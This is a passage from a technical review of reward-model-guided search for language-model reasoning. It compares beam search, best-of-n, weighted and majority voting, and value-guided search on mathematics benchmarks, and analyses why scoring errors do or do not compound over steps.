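A similar bias could reduce accuracy on a task where the answer as a whole must meet a condition. For example, a slight preference for wordy steps does no harm unless the solution has to fit a length limit.

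The bias in this example is artificial, but ordinary training errors have similar effects. Rohatgi and colleagues trained neural networks to estimate the value function for the same task. Step-by-step sampling ended up further from the target than a method that can backtrack did, and the gap widened as the strings got longer.

### Scores that arrive one step late

In another example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the scores contain the right information but arrive too late to use. The base model writes 0s and 1s equally often, and the reward is the share of 1s in the finished string. The target distribution gives more weight to strings with more 1s, so each symbol is a 1 with probability e/(1 + e), or about 73%. Sampling with the exact value function therefore gives an average reward of about 0.73.

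If the reward model instead scores each prefix with the exact value of the prefix one symbol earlier, its scores are always within a factor of two of the true values. But the two candidates for the next symbol extend the same prefix, so they get identical scores. The system therefore chooses between them at random, and its average reward is 0.50, the same as the base model's without a reward model.

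This example shows that step-by-step sampling uses only the differences between scores for competing next steps. A reward model can therefore assess every prefix fairly well and still not help choose the next step. The example does not show growth in the average reward, since the loss of 0.23 is the same for strings of any length.

The late scores still show whether the previous symbol was a good one. A beam search that keeps two prefixes and tries both symbols after each could use this information. After the first symbol, it would always keep the two continuations of the better prefix and finish with a string of 1s, except possibly for the last symbol. A search that can backtrack could also use the late scores.

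Delays like this can arise in training when some prefixes are much harder to judge than others. Rohatgi and colleagues built a task in which the value of many prefixes depends on whether a certain count is odd or even, a pattern that is notoriously hard for neural networks to learn. Other positions in the string reveal the answer, so a trained model tends to detect a bad choice only after more text has followed it.

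### Why a low average error is not enough

Developers usually measure a reward model's average error, which can be very small even when the model gives a search no guidance. Rohatgi and colleagues describe a problem where one string of T zeros and ones earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. The estimated value is 0 for every prefix in the first half and exact after that. For T = 40, no estimate is off by more than one in a million, because the true values in the first half are that small. Yet the search has to guess the first 20 symbols, which have about a million possible combinations, before the estimates become useful.

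As with whole answers, an average over the base model's chains can hide failures in places the base model rarely reaches. In another of Rohatgi and colleagues' constructions, the base model takes a particular first step once in every T⁴ attempts, while the target takes it half the time. After that step, the reward model gives all continuations of the same length the same score, so its scores don't distinguish good ones from bad.

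The mean squared error (measured on the logarithm of the value) is tiny on the base model's chains, because they almost never take that step, and on the target's chains, because they nearly always follow the one continuation that is scored correctly. Even so, no method that relies on these scores without access to the true reward can reliably find the target's answers, however much computation it uses. A small mean squared error on the base model's answers is enough for good results with a single selection, as Huang and colleagues' bounds show, but not with a long series of selections.

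Always choosing the highest scores can lead to a poor result even when the scores are exact. Suppose a base model generates random 20-symbol strings of zeros and ones. Any string that starts with 1 gets a reward of 1/512. A string that starts with 0 gets a reward of 1 if its last ten symbols are all 0, and 0 otherwise. The average reward is 1/512 after a first 1 and 1/1,024 after a first 0, so beam search that scores prefixes by average reward discards every prefix that starts with 0 unless it keeps more than 512 prefixes. It then ends with a reward of 1/512. Sampling strings in proportion to their rewards gives an average reward of more than 1/3.

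Beam search fails here because the value function predicts how well the base model would do without further selection. A search that also selects later steps can do much better than this prediction, and the prefix that could lead to the best result may have a low average result without that selection.

Right-or-wrong problems do not have this trap if the scores are exact and the search can try every possible next step. The value of a prefix is an average over its continuations, so at least one continuation has a value at least as high as the prefix's. If the search always takes the best continuation, the value never falls, and the search ends with a right answer whenever the base model had any chance of reaching one. Any failure on these problems must therefore come from errors in the scores or from a limited choice of candidates.

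### When errors do not grow with length

Rohatgi and colleagues also find that step-by-step sampling does not amplify errors when the value function is consistent. They call a value function consistent if the value of every prefix equals the average value of its continuations, weighted by how often the base model writes them. The exact value function is consistent, but a consistent function can still be wrong.

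The biased scores in the strings example are not consistent. The average score of a prefix's continuations is 5% higher than the prefix's own score if the prefix ends in b, and 4.5% lower if it ends in a. The system therefore encounters a new error at every letter.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if a value function is consistent and within a factor κ of the truth, the distance from the target is at most √(2 ln κ), plus a small error from the sampling procedure. The number of steps does not appear in this limit. A consistent function is the exact value function for some other target, so step-by-step sampling reproduces that target at any length. The distance between the two targets depends only on errors in the scores of finished answers.

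For errors of 10%, the formula gives a limit of 0.44, while a direct calculation of the worst case gives only about 0.05. The inconsistent scores in the strings example also had errors of at most 10%, but they produced a distance of 0.98 at 10,000 letters.

One way to guarantee consistency is to train a second language model and derive the scores from its probabilities. Each new step multiplies the prefix's score by the ratio of the second model's probability for that step to the base model's. Because the second model's probabilities add up to 1, the average score of continuations sampled from the base model always equals the prefix's score. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest this explains why earlier experiments found such implicit value functions better at guiding small steps, although they may be harder to learn.

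Consistent scores can still be inaccurate. If the second model is poor, the system will reproduce a poor target. In Jia and colleagues' tests on MATH-500, an implicit reward model selected right answers 49.6% of the time on average, compared with 50.2% for majority voting and 53.8% for a model trained on rollout labels. This is only indirect evidence, because the tests selected among whole answers and scored each one by its lowest-scoring step, which discards the benefit of consistency.

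The usual training method, regression on the rewards of rollouts, does not require a prefix's score to be consistent with the scores of its continuations. For example, a prefix with a true value of 0.50 might have two equally likely continuations worth 0.60 and 0.40. A trained model might score the prefix 0.52 and the continuations 0.55 and 0.39. No score is off by more than 0.05, but the continuations' scores average 0.47, about 10% below the prefix's score.

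Zhu and Lu call this kind of gap the Bellman error. They distinguish regression from training methods that try to reduce the gap directly by making each prefix's score agree with the scores one step later. Regression would also remove the gap if it found the exact value function, but with limited data, a reward model can have low regression error and still introduce a new inconsistency at every step.

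## Experiments with step-by-step search on reasoning problems

In theory, small scoring errors can ruin a step-by-step search. In experiments on reasoning problems, search with a trained reward model usually beats a single attempt by the same base model, often by a wide margin, but it does not reliably beat simpler methods that use no more compute. The base models in these tests are all small or old by current standards, so the comparisons between methods matter more than the exact accuracies.

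### Guided search against repeated sampling

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with repeated sampling, which draws complete solutions independently. They fine-tuned two base models, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, on GSM8K or MATH. They guided the search with either a value model, which learned to predict whether a partial solution would reach the right answer, or a process reward model trained on Math-Shepherd's step labels.

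At each step, the search generated eight continuations of every path it was keeping, then kept the highest-scoring eighth of all the continuations. A search with 32 paths therefore ended with 32 complete solutions, which Yu and colleagues compared with 32 independent attempts. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of the k solutions was correct.

On GSM8K, search guided by the process reward model beat a single attempt by over 20 points when it used one path. Repeated sampling had overtaken it by 16 paths and led by about 5 points at 32. The reversal was larger on MATH, where repeated sampling passed the search guided by the value model at four paths. At 32 paths, repeated sampling led that search by about 20 points and the search guided by the process reward model by nearly 30.

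The table shows the lead of search over repeated sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath at each of MATH's five difficulty levels.

| Reward model and number of paths | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model, 1 path | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
| Value model, 32 paths | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |
| Process reward model, 1 path | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 |
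| Process reward model, 32 paths | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

With 32 paths, search fell furthest behind on the harder problems, which it is supposed to help with. The deficit was larger on unfamiliar difficulty levels. When Yu and colleagues left Level 5 problems out of training, the value-model search's deficit on that level grew from 23.9 to 32.8 points.

These comparisons give both methods the same number of finished solutions, but the search produces roughly eight times as much text because it writes eight continuations for each path it keeps. With the computation used for 32 searched solutions, repeated sampling could have drawn about 256. This makes the search's early lead less impressive and its later deficit worse.

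The choice of pass@k matters even more. With one path it is the same as ordinary accuracy, but with 32 it depends mostly on how varied the solutions are. If the base model solves a problem 10% of the time, at least one of 32 independent attempts will be right 97% of the time. If a beam search instead ends with 32 solutions that all grew from the same early steps, they might all be right 60% of the time and all be wrong otherwise. Its pass@32 would then be only 60%, even though each of its solutions would be six times as likely to be right as a single attempt from the base model.

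The deficit at 32 paths is therefore evidence that search loses variety and prunes good paths, but not that someone who wants a single answer would get a worse one. Pass@k is the right measure when a perfect checker makes the final choice, as in formal theorem proving.

Yu and colleagues also looked for where each search failed. They used the value model, generated 64 candidates per step and kept eight. They completed each candidate prefix four times on GSM8K and 16 times on MATH, and counted a prefix as valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, depending on the base model and dataset, the search had discarded every valid prefix at some step. In the rest, the base model had not generated a valid prefix.

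This rule is as generous as Math-Shepherd's hard labels. On MATH, a prefix that leads to the right answer only 5% of the time would count as valid more often than not. Some of the discarded prefixes probably had little chance of reaching the right answer, hardly more than the ones the search kept. The failures were also concentrated at steps where few candidates were valid, which is where such near-ties are most likely.

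A further test covered only the first step, with up to 256 candidates. As the number of candidates grew, more problems had at least one valid first step, but the share of problems for which the reward model kept a valid one rose only slightly, levelled off or fell. Because this happened within a single selection, at least part of the damage in these searches comes from over-optimisation at individual steps rather than from errors growing along the chain.

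### When the system must give one answer

Snell and colleagues compared the accuracy of beam search and best-of-n on 500 MATH problems, using Google's PaLM 2-S* as the base model. Both methods had equal budgets of up to 256 solutions. For each problem, each method added up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer and returned the answer with the highest total.

Beam search did much better than best-of-n at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and it often did worse as the budget approached 256. Some searches ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others produced solutions of only one or two steps. Both suggest that the search had found kinds of text that the reward model overrated.

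Snell and colleagues also tried a lookahead search, which generates up to three further steps before scoring a candidate. It generally did worse than the other methods at the same compute budget, even though looking ahead should make the scores more accurate. Part of the reason is that looking three steps ahead takes four times as much compute per candidate by their accounting, so the search can compare only a quarter as many.

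Later comparisons don't settle whether beam search or best-of-n is better. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, tested both with the same process reward model on four sets of mathematics problems, using two small base models and budgets of 16 and 64. Ordinary beam search did worse than best-of-n in nine of the 16 comparisons, better in five, and equally well in two.

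Beam search did relatively better at the larger budget, unlike in Snell and colleagues' tests. It scored higher in one of eight comparisons with 16 solutions and in four of eight with 64. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500, for example, it scored 72.4% against 75.2% at the smaller budget and 76.6% against 76.8% at the larger one. Most of the differences were small, and two of the four problem sets have only 30 problems each, so the trend is weak evidence either way.

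Whether beam search beats best-of-n can also depend on the base model. In *Fixing the Broken Compass*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) used the same process reward model with two base models. With Qwen2.5-3B, beam search solved 73% of MATH problems and best-of-n solved 61%, but with Llama 3.1 8B, beam search solved 56% and best-of-n solved 62%. Repeating the Qwen comparison five times narrowed the gap to 69.8% against 65.2%. When they compared token use, beam search used about 27,000 tokens per MATH problem, against 11,600 for best-of-n.

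In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) found that none of the tree searches they tested outperformed best-of-n, although all used more computation. They paired a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with the process reward model made for it. Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of prefixes and keeps returning to the most promising ones, was one of the better tree searches.

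Cinquin and colleagues blame the reward model's scoring of unfinished solutions, which best-of-n doesn't need. Their model estimated the value of unfinished solutions poorly and became less reliable deeper into a solution. Joo and Klabjan's theory instead assumes that scores are noisiest at the start, when the final answer is furthest away. If reliability falls with depth, an error rate measured on early steps will understate the risk later in a long chain.

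### How wide a beam should be

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) proposes an upper limit on how many candidates to compare at each step. In its model, a step has n candidates, one right and the rest wrong. The right one is better by Δ, and every score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ.

The right candidate's error averages zero because there is only one of it. The highest error among the n − 1 wrong candidates is much larger, approximately σ√(2 ln(n − 1)). Once this exceeds Δ, the best-scored wrong candidate beats the right one on average. Setting the two equal gives the largest useful pool:

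n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

Their beam search of width k keeps k prefixes and generates k continuations of each, which gives a pool of k² candidates. The largest useful width is √n̂, rounded down.

| Quality gap Δ, in units of σ | Largest useful pool | Largest useful width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2 |
| 3 | 91 | 9 |
| 4 | 2,982 | 54 |

The maximum useful beam width depends heavily on the quality of the reward model. By this formula, cutting the scoring error from half the gap to a quarter of it would raise that width from 2 to 54. Dalal and colleagues conclude that developers should improve the scores before widening the beam.

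However, the formula depends on the unrealistic assumption that the pool contains only one right candidate, however large it gets. Every added candidate is therefore wrong, so widening the search can only do harm. With a gap of 2.33σ, the right candidate has the highest score 95% of the time in a pool of two, 70% in a pool of 16 and 44% in a pool of 100. The formula puts the limit at 16, but there is no sudden change at that size. Even in a pool of 100, choosing the highest score is far better than choosing at random, which would succeed 1% of the time.

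A larger pool usually contains more right candidates too, and they also benefit from errors that happen to raise their scores. The next table shows how much higher, on average, the largest such error is among the wrong candidates than among the right ones.

| Candidates | One right candidate | A quarter of candidates right |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.74σ | 0.60σ |
| 100 | 2.50σ | 0.44σ |
| 10,000 | 3.85σ | 0.29σ |

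If only one candidate is right, the advantage of the wrong ones increases as the pool grows. If a quarter are right, that advantage shrinks, and any real difference in quality eventually decides the outcome. This is why independent sampling of whole answers keeps improving under the same normally distributed errors. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that several right candidates would make selection easier, and they call their limit cautious. The one-candidate assumption is most realistic at a hard step that the base model almost never gets right.

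The experiments tested the theory on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic, with three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and search widths from 1 to 4. At width 1 there is only one candidate, so nothing is selected. One set of searches used Math-Shepherd's process reward model. The other used perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. Each base model scored its own text, with higher scores for less surprising text.

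| Base model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Process reward model, width 1 | Process reward model, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

With the process reward model, width 4 raised scores by between 3.4 and 8.9 points. With perplexity, it barely changed Qwen's score and lowered Llama's by 5.4 points and Mistral's by 3.9. These losses are uncertain, because the standard errors at width 4 were 3.4 points for Llama and 2.7 for Mistral. The gains are uncertain too, but all three models improved.

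These results agree with the theory but barely test it. Dalal and colleagues did not measure Δ or σ. They inferred a limit of 1 for perplexity because wider beams did not help, and a limit of at least 4 for the process reward model because width 4 did best. Almost any pattern of results would have fitted some value of the limit. They also tried no width above 4, so the predicted decline with a good reward model remains unobserved. At width 4, one run on a single subject already took about a week on one A100 processor. Every comparison is with a single attempt, so best-of-n might improve results at least as much with the same compute.

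The losses with perplexity, if real, probably have a different cause. When scoring errors are independent and equally large for all candidates, and correct candidates score higher on average, the highest-scoring candidate is at least as likely to be correct as a random one. Accuracy can therefore fall below that of a single attempt only if the scores favour wrong steps in some way. Perplexity may well do this, since a common mistake can be more predictable than a correct but unusual step.

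The reward model also distinguishes poorly between candidates. In 44% of 2,770 selections on high-school biology questions, the two highest scores differed by less than 0.1. In one of these, the search chose a wrong path that scored −3.0405 over the right one, which scored −3.0496. Dalal and colleagues suggest checking for such small margins in a trial run, which can be done without knowing the right answers.

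### Easy and hard problems

Beam search can help on some problems and hurt on others, which an average over all of them can hide. Snell and colleagues divided their problems into five equal groups according to how often the base model solved them in 2,048 attempts. On the two easiest groups, beam search became less accurate as its budget grew, while best-of-n did not. On the next two groups, beam search consistently beat best-of-n. On the hardest group, no method made much progress.

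They argue that on easy problems the reward model already judges most solutions correctly, so stronger selection mainly amplifies its remaining errors. On harder problems, the base model seldom finds a correct solution unaided, so the reward model's guidance helps more than its errors hurt.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared best-of-n with majority voting, which uses no reward model. They grouped MATH-500 problems by how often Qwen2.5-3B solved them in ten attempts, then sampled 128 solutions to each problem.

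| Difficulty for the base model | Majority voting | Best-of-n, outcome reward model | Best-of-n, process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 98.8% | 99.4% | 88.3% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 92.8% | 71.1% |
| 3 | 80.4% | 69.6% | 78.6% |
| 4 | 49.2% | 58.5% | 53.8% |
| 5 (hardest) | 5.3% | 17.3% | 21.8% |
| All problems | 65.4% | 67.8% | 62.2% |

The process reward model lost 28 points in the second group and gained more than 16 in the hardest. With Monte Carlo tree search, too, choosing the highest-reward path did worse than majority voting on easy problems.

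Part of this contrast comes from Li and colleagues sorting the problems by how often the base model solved them. Majority voting is almost certain to succeed on a problem the model solves nine times in ten, and almost certain to fail on one it solves at most once in ten. Sorting by MATH's own difficulty levels avoids this. The gain over voting on the hardest problems is then smaller, but the loss on the easiest ones is no smaller. At Level 1, best-of-n with the process reward model scored 79% and voting scored 93%. At Level 5, best-of-n scored 46% and voting scored 37%.

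The harm on easy problems also depends on the dataset. On GSM8K, using the same process reward model lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points in the easiest group and raised it in every other group, increasing overall accuracy from 83.2% to 87.8%.

Snell and colleagues found that search helps on harder problems, while Yu and colleagues measured losses there, mostly because they counted different things. Pass@k requires only one right solution among the attempts, and 32 independent attempts at a hard problem may well include one. But a system that must give one answer has to recognise that solution among 31 wrong ones. A search that loses variety can still raise the share of right solutions among those that remain, which makes the final choice easier.

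Li and colleagues also examined which wrong solutions the reward models selected. As they drew more solutions per problem, the reward models switched more often from a right solution to a wrong one. The highest-scoring wrong solution usually had a final answer that appeared fewer than five times in the sample. Li and colleagues suggest that reward models score such solutions inaccurately because few appear in their training data. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes the base model's output more random, had a similar effect. Best-of-n became less accurate, while majority voting and pass@k held steady except at the highest temperatures.

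However, accuracy stayed roughly flat as more solutions were sampled. With Qwen2.5-3B on MATH, best-of-n scored 64% with 16 solutions, 67% with 32, 66% with 64 and 63% with 128. The additional mistakes roughly cancelled the benefit of finding more correct solutions.

### Long chains of thought

Most of these experiments used fairly short solutions. Yu and colleagues stopped their searches after 10 steps on GSM8K and 30 on MATH, and Dalal and colleagues stopped after 24. Reasoning models, which developers train to think at length before answering, write far more. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested search on a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model whose solutions averaged 12,793 tokens.

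Dividing such long text into meaningful steps is difficult, so the researchers used blocks of a fixed number of tokens. They trained a value model of the same size on 2.5 million solutions and used it to select among candidate blocks of 4,096 tokens. They then chose the final answer by a vote among the finished solutions, weighted by each solution's estimated value. The test set was 120 problems from four high-school mathematics competitions, and each method had a budget of 256 solutions per problem.

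| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single attempt | 19.4% |
| Majority voting | 39.7% |
| Voting weighted by the value model | 43.2% |
| Search, then weighted voting | 45.7% |

Repeated attempts and voting produced most of the improvement, and search added another 2.5 points. The benefit of search disappeared when the final answer came from the single highest-scoring solution instead of a vote. This suggests that errors in the final choice can cancel out the gains from earlier selections.

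A control experiment confirmed that the value model gave useful guidance partway through a solution. Wang, Zhou and colleagues chose the intermediate blocks at random and kept everything else the same, including the weighted vote. Random selection was less accurate than the guided search, and a mixture of the two fell roughly in between.

Some of the gain may come from more solutions finishing within the length limit. Up to half of the base model's solutions hit that limit before reaching an answer. The value model had learned to count unfinished solutions as failures, and search shortened the average solution by 12%.

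Two existing process reward models, each with 7 billion parameters, were much less useful. Guiding the search with them still beat using them to weight votes, but by only 0.4 points. Wang, Zhou and colleagues think this is because the long solutions were too unlike the models' training data.

The researchers' own value model transferred only partly to larger base models. With a 7-billion-parameter model, search scored 56.4%, against 50.5% for majority voting. With a 14-billion-parameter model, search scored only slightly higher than majority voting, 61.0% to 59.6%, and trailed it by 7.4 points on one of the four competitions.

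These results are encouraging for long text, but they are little evidence about long series of selections. Searched solutions averaged 11,219 tokens, so with blocks of 4,096 tokens, a typical one involved only about three selections and errors had few chances to compound.

### Separating the effect of length

Longer problems are usually harder, and their later steps may be less familiar to the reward model, so a fall in accuracy on long problems doesn't show that errors have compounded. A direct test would lengthen the chains while keeping the reward model's accuracy at each step the same. A search found no 2026 experiment of this kind on real reasoning problems. Simulations and artificial tasks, such as Rohatgi and colleagues' letter strings, come closest to such a test.

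Wang, Zhou and colleagues varied the number of selections by changing the block size from 16 to 16,384 tokens while keeping the base model and value model fixed. They used the 30 problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. An 11,219-token solution would involve about 700 selections with 16-token blocks, while many solutions would fit into a single 16,384-token block. Accuracy was highest with 4,096-token blocks at all three budgets they tested, and it declined with smaller blocks.

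Errors that build up with each selection would produce this decline, but so would other effects. Two continuations of 16 tokens are often almost the same, so any difference in their true value is small compared with the scoring error. Frequent selection also removes alternatives before they can develop. The experiment supports selecting less often but doesn't show which of these causes is responsible.

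Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with Monte Carlo tree search, which was most accurate when they limited the tree to a depth of 3 or 5 and less accurate with deeper trees and the same reward models. They conclude that visiting too many intermediate states can reduce accuracy, and that the best number of steps for a search may differ from the number a person would use. As with block size, a deeper tree changes which solutions the search explores as well as how often it relies on the reward model's scores.

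Joo and Klabjan made the process reward model's scores worse by adding normally distributed noise to them during beam search on 100 MATH-500 problems. They derive a version of the survival calculation, but they didn't change the length of the problems, so their experiment doesn't measure how the risk grows with length.

Accuracy fell by 12.7% of its original value when the noise had a standard deviation of 1, and by 16.9% when it was 3. The paper gives the original accuracy as 76% in one place and 71% in another, but only 71% fits these declines, which correspond to final accuracies of 62% and 59%. With the least noise, a standard deviation of 0.1, accuracy was 73%, but this two-problem increase could easily be chance.

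## Why approximate reward models still bring gains

Most of the failures described so far come from constructed examples, very large samples or many selections in a row. When a system selects once among finished answers, an imperfect reward model usually helps. Several features of reasoning problems explain why its errors often do little harm.

### Evidence from finished solutions

Lightman and colleagues' process reward model picked a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 MATH problems when choosing among 1,860 solutions to each. They also tested it on American exam questions published too late to appear in the base model's training data. The table shows accuracy with 100 solutions per question.

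| Exam | Process reward model | Outcome reward model | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All questions | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The process reward model beat voting on every exam. The outcome reward model did worse than voting on the three AP exams, which cover advanced high-school courses, but beat it by 16 points on the AMC, a mathematics competition. A mediocre reward model can therefore help a lot on problems where the most common answer is usually wrong, even if it does worse than voting where that answer is usually right.

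Lightman and colleagues chose one problem, simplifying tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, to show their process reward model at its best. The base model solved it about once in 1,000 attempts, so a sample of 1,860 would contain about two correct solutions. The reward model ranked a correct one first. It missed errors in other problems. In one about two people exchanging colored balls, it accepted a solution that counted five favorable outcomes instead of ten.

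The team's labelling method may have helped. At each of ten stages, they ranked new solutions with their current reward model, sent the highest-scoring wrong ones to the graders, and retrained the model on the results. This concentrated the labels at the top of the ranking, where errors most affect best-of-n. In a smaller experiment, choosing convincing wrong solutions made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing solutions at random, but repeatedly retraining the model that chose them brought no further improvement.

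Setlur and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, compared best-of-n using a learned verifier with a method that uses no verifier. For the second method, they fine-tuned a model on records of several wrong attempts followed by a right one, so that it would learn to revise its own answers. Best-of-n made better use of additional compute and training data.

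They also prove that the verifier's advantage grows with the square root of the token budget under two conditions. The first is that the base model's correct solutions vary widely in length and style. A model trained to imitate them has to learn all this variety, while a verifier only has to tell right from wrong. The second is that the base model has a reasonable chance of writing solutions clearly better than its own average. On problems where its solutions were very similar, the method without a verifier did better.

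Learned verifiers also help with long programming tasks. *SWE-Lego* (2026) trained one to read the full record of an attempt to fix a software problem and estimate the chance that the fix works. When this verifier chose among 16 attempts by an 8-billion-parameter model, the chosen attempts solved 49.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. Two earlier verifiers, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, reached 47.0% and 44.0% on the same attempts. The new verifier has only 8 billion parameters, so a larger verifier isn't necessarily better.

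With only a few attempts, a verifier that output a score directly performed about as well as one that generated its verdict as text. As the number of attempts grew, the direct-scoring verifier stopped improving, while the one that generated text continued to improve.

### Only differences between scores matter

A reward model can be far off on every answer and still choose well. Suppose it misjudges how hard each problem is, which shifts all the scores for that problem by the same amount. These shifts have a standard deviation of 0.3, and each answer also has its own error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The typical error in a score would be 0.32, but only the errors specific to each answer can change which answer wins. Huang and colleagues' bound for best-of-n uses the full squared error, so it would overstate the effect of scoring errors about threefold in this case.

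Step-by-step search likewise depends only on the differences between candidates for the next step, so overrating their shared prefix may do no harm. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (Xiong, Payani and Fekri, 2026) relies on this to train models on pairs of alternative steps. The training requires knowing which step is more likely to lead to a right answer, but not the exact probabilities. A model with 1.5 billion parameters estimated future success about as accurately as one with 8 billion, and much faster, although Xiong and colleagues used the base model for the hardest problems.

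A verifier can also compare answers directly. *V₁* (2026), which has a model check its own parallel answers, reports that judging them in pairs works significantly better than scoring each one alone.

Cancellation doesn't help a system that accepts any answer scoring above a fixed threshold, since a shift in all the scores changes how many pass. It also doesn't remove a bias toward polished or wordy answers, because that error varies between candidates.

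A reward model can be even less precise when selection is mild. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) generated the first 512 tokens of 64 solutions, kept the 16 openings that a process reward model scored highest, and let the base model finish only those. A majority vote among the 16 was about as accurate as a vote among all 64 and used less than 30% of the tokens. Average accuracy changed by between −0.1 and +1.1 points across four base models. Two much larger reward models did no better than the 7-billion-parameter one. Keeping any 16 openings would probably have achieved some of the saving, since adding another 48 votes often changes accuracy little.

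### Voting with scores

Weighted voting returns the final answer whose chains have the highest total score. Suppose a base model writes eight solutions to the cookie problem, whose correct answer is 6.

| Final answer | Scores | Number of chains | Highest score | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (right) | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 3 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 | 4 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

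Best-of-n returns 3, because the reward model overrates one bad solution. Majority voting returns 5, the most common mistake. Weighted voting returns 6.

When scores run from 0 to 1, a single chain can add at most 1 to an answer's total in weighted voting, which limits the effect of one overrated solution. In a large sample, an answer's total is roughly proportional to the share of chains that reach it times their average score. Weighted voting therefore depends on average scores rather than on the single highest score, which decides best-of-n. If 10% of chains reach the right answer and 30% share the same wrong one, weighted voting succeeds when the right chains score, on average, more than three times as high as the wrong ones.

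This becomes a weakness when right answers are rare. In the tan 100° problem, two right chains could give their answer a total score of at most 2. If 300 chains shared a wrong answer, an average score of 0.01 would give that answer a total of 3. Best-of-n would still select the right answer if one of the two right chains had the highest score.

Experiments with weighted voting have had mixed results. Wang, Zhou and colleagues found that step-by-step search lost its advantage without a weighted vote at the end. But Lightman and colleagues found no noticeable gain from adding one to their process reward model. In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) found that weighted voting made a process reward model less accurate on all five of their mathematics datasets. In one of their examples, another verifier gave the highest score to the only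 correct solution out of 16, but the weighted vote then discarded it.

### Many routes to the same answer

Voting works because right solutions agree on the final answer, while wrong ones often disagree. Suppose 30% of chains are right and the rest are spread evenly over ten wrong answers. Out of 64 chains, about 19 will reach the right answer and four or five will reach each wrong one. The right answer will almost always win, even though most chains are wrong. If all the wrong chains reached the same wrong answer, the right answer would almost always lose.

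*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, shows how much voting among sampled answers can raise accuracy without a reward model. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output solved 55.5% of problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) in single attempts and 83.3% when the most common of 64 answers was used. For GPT-4o, an older model that did not reason at length, voting raised accuracy only from 9.3% to 13.4%. A fair test of a reward model therefore has to compare it with voting as well as with a single attempt.

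Kim and colleagues trained a verifier to use both agreement and scores. It takes the base model's internal representations of all the answers as input and estimates the chance that each answer is right. With 64 solutions per problem, it reached 58.7% accuracy on AMC 12 problems, compared with 55.2% for the next best method, a process reward model. Majority voting was the least accurate method on every dataset.

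A version of the same verifier that was given only one answer at a time did no better than a very simple scoring model, so the improvement came from comparing answers. The verifier also took only 0.006 seconds to judge 16 solutions, while a language model that read and compared them took about 130 seconds. However, the verifier needs access to the base model's internal states, and its advantage became clear only with 16 or more solutions.

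### Recovering from early errors

The survival calculation treats every error as permanent. Suppose instead that at each step, a chain on a right path has a 2% chance of leaving it, and a chain that has left has a 10% chance of returning. After many steps, the chance that a chain is on a right path is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.02), or 83%, and it is about the same at 200 steps as at 2,000. If chains could never return, only 2% would still be on a right path after 200 steps. A 1% chance of returning at each step would raise that to 33%, so even unreliable repair makes a large difference.

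Reasoning models repair some of their mistakes. DeepSeek reports that R1 learned to check its steps, backtrack and try other approaches when an attempt failed. But Liao and colleagues argue that people overestimate this ability. They had a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output answer each question immediately after its first reasoning step. When this early answer was wrong, the final solutions were on average 40% less accurate than when the early answer was right.

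This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of early errors, because a sound but unfinished first step can also produce a wrong early answer. In their second experiment, Liao and colleagues took a correct write-up of a solution, changed its answer by 1 or 10, and placed the text at the start of the model's reasoning. Accuracy was 28.5% with the error and 94.8% without it. For a second model, Qwen3-8B, the figures were 37.0% and 71.4%. It seems to be very hard for a model to recover from an almost complete solution with a plausible wrong number.

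The losses were smaller when the errors came from a model's own work. For 53 competition problems, the researchers collected faulty first steps that two smaller models had failed to recover from. Most of the eight models they tested lost between 3.7 and 11.4 percentage points (two to six problems) when they had to continue from these steps. The largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, solved 47.2% of the problems with or without the faulty step. This is only weak evidence that recovery improves with model size, because it comes from one model on 53 problems.

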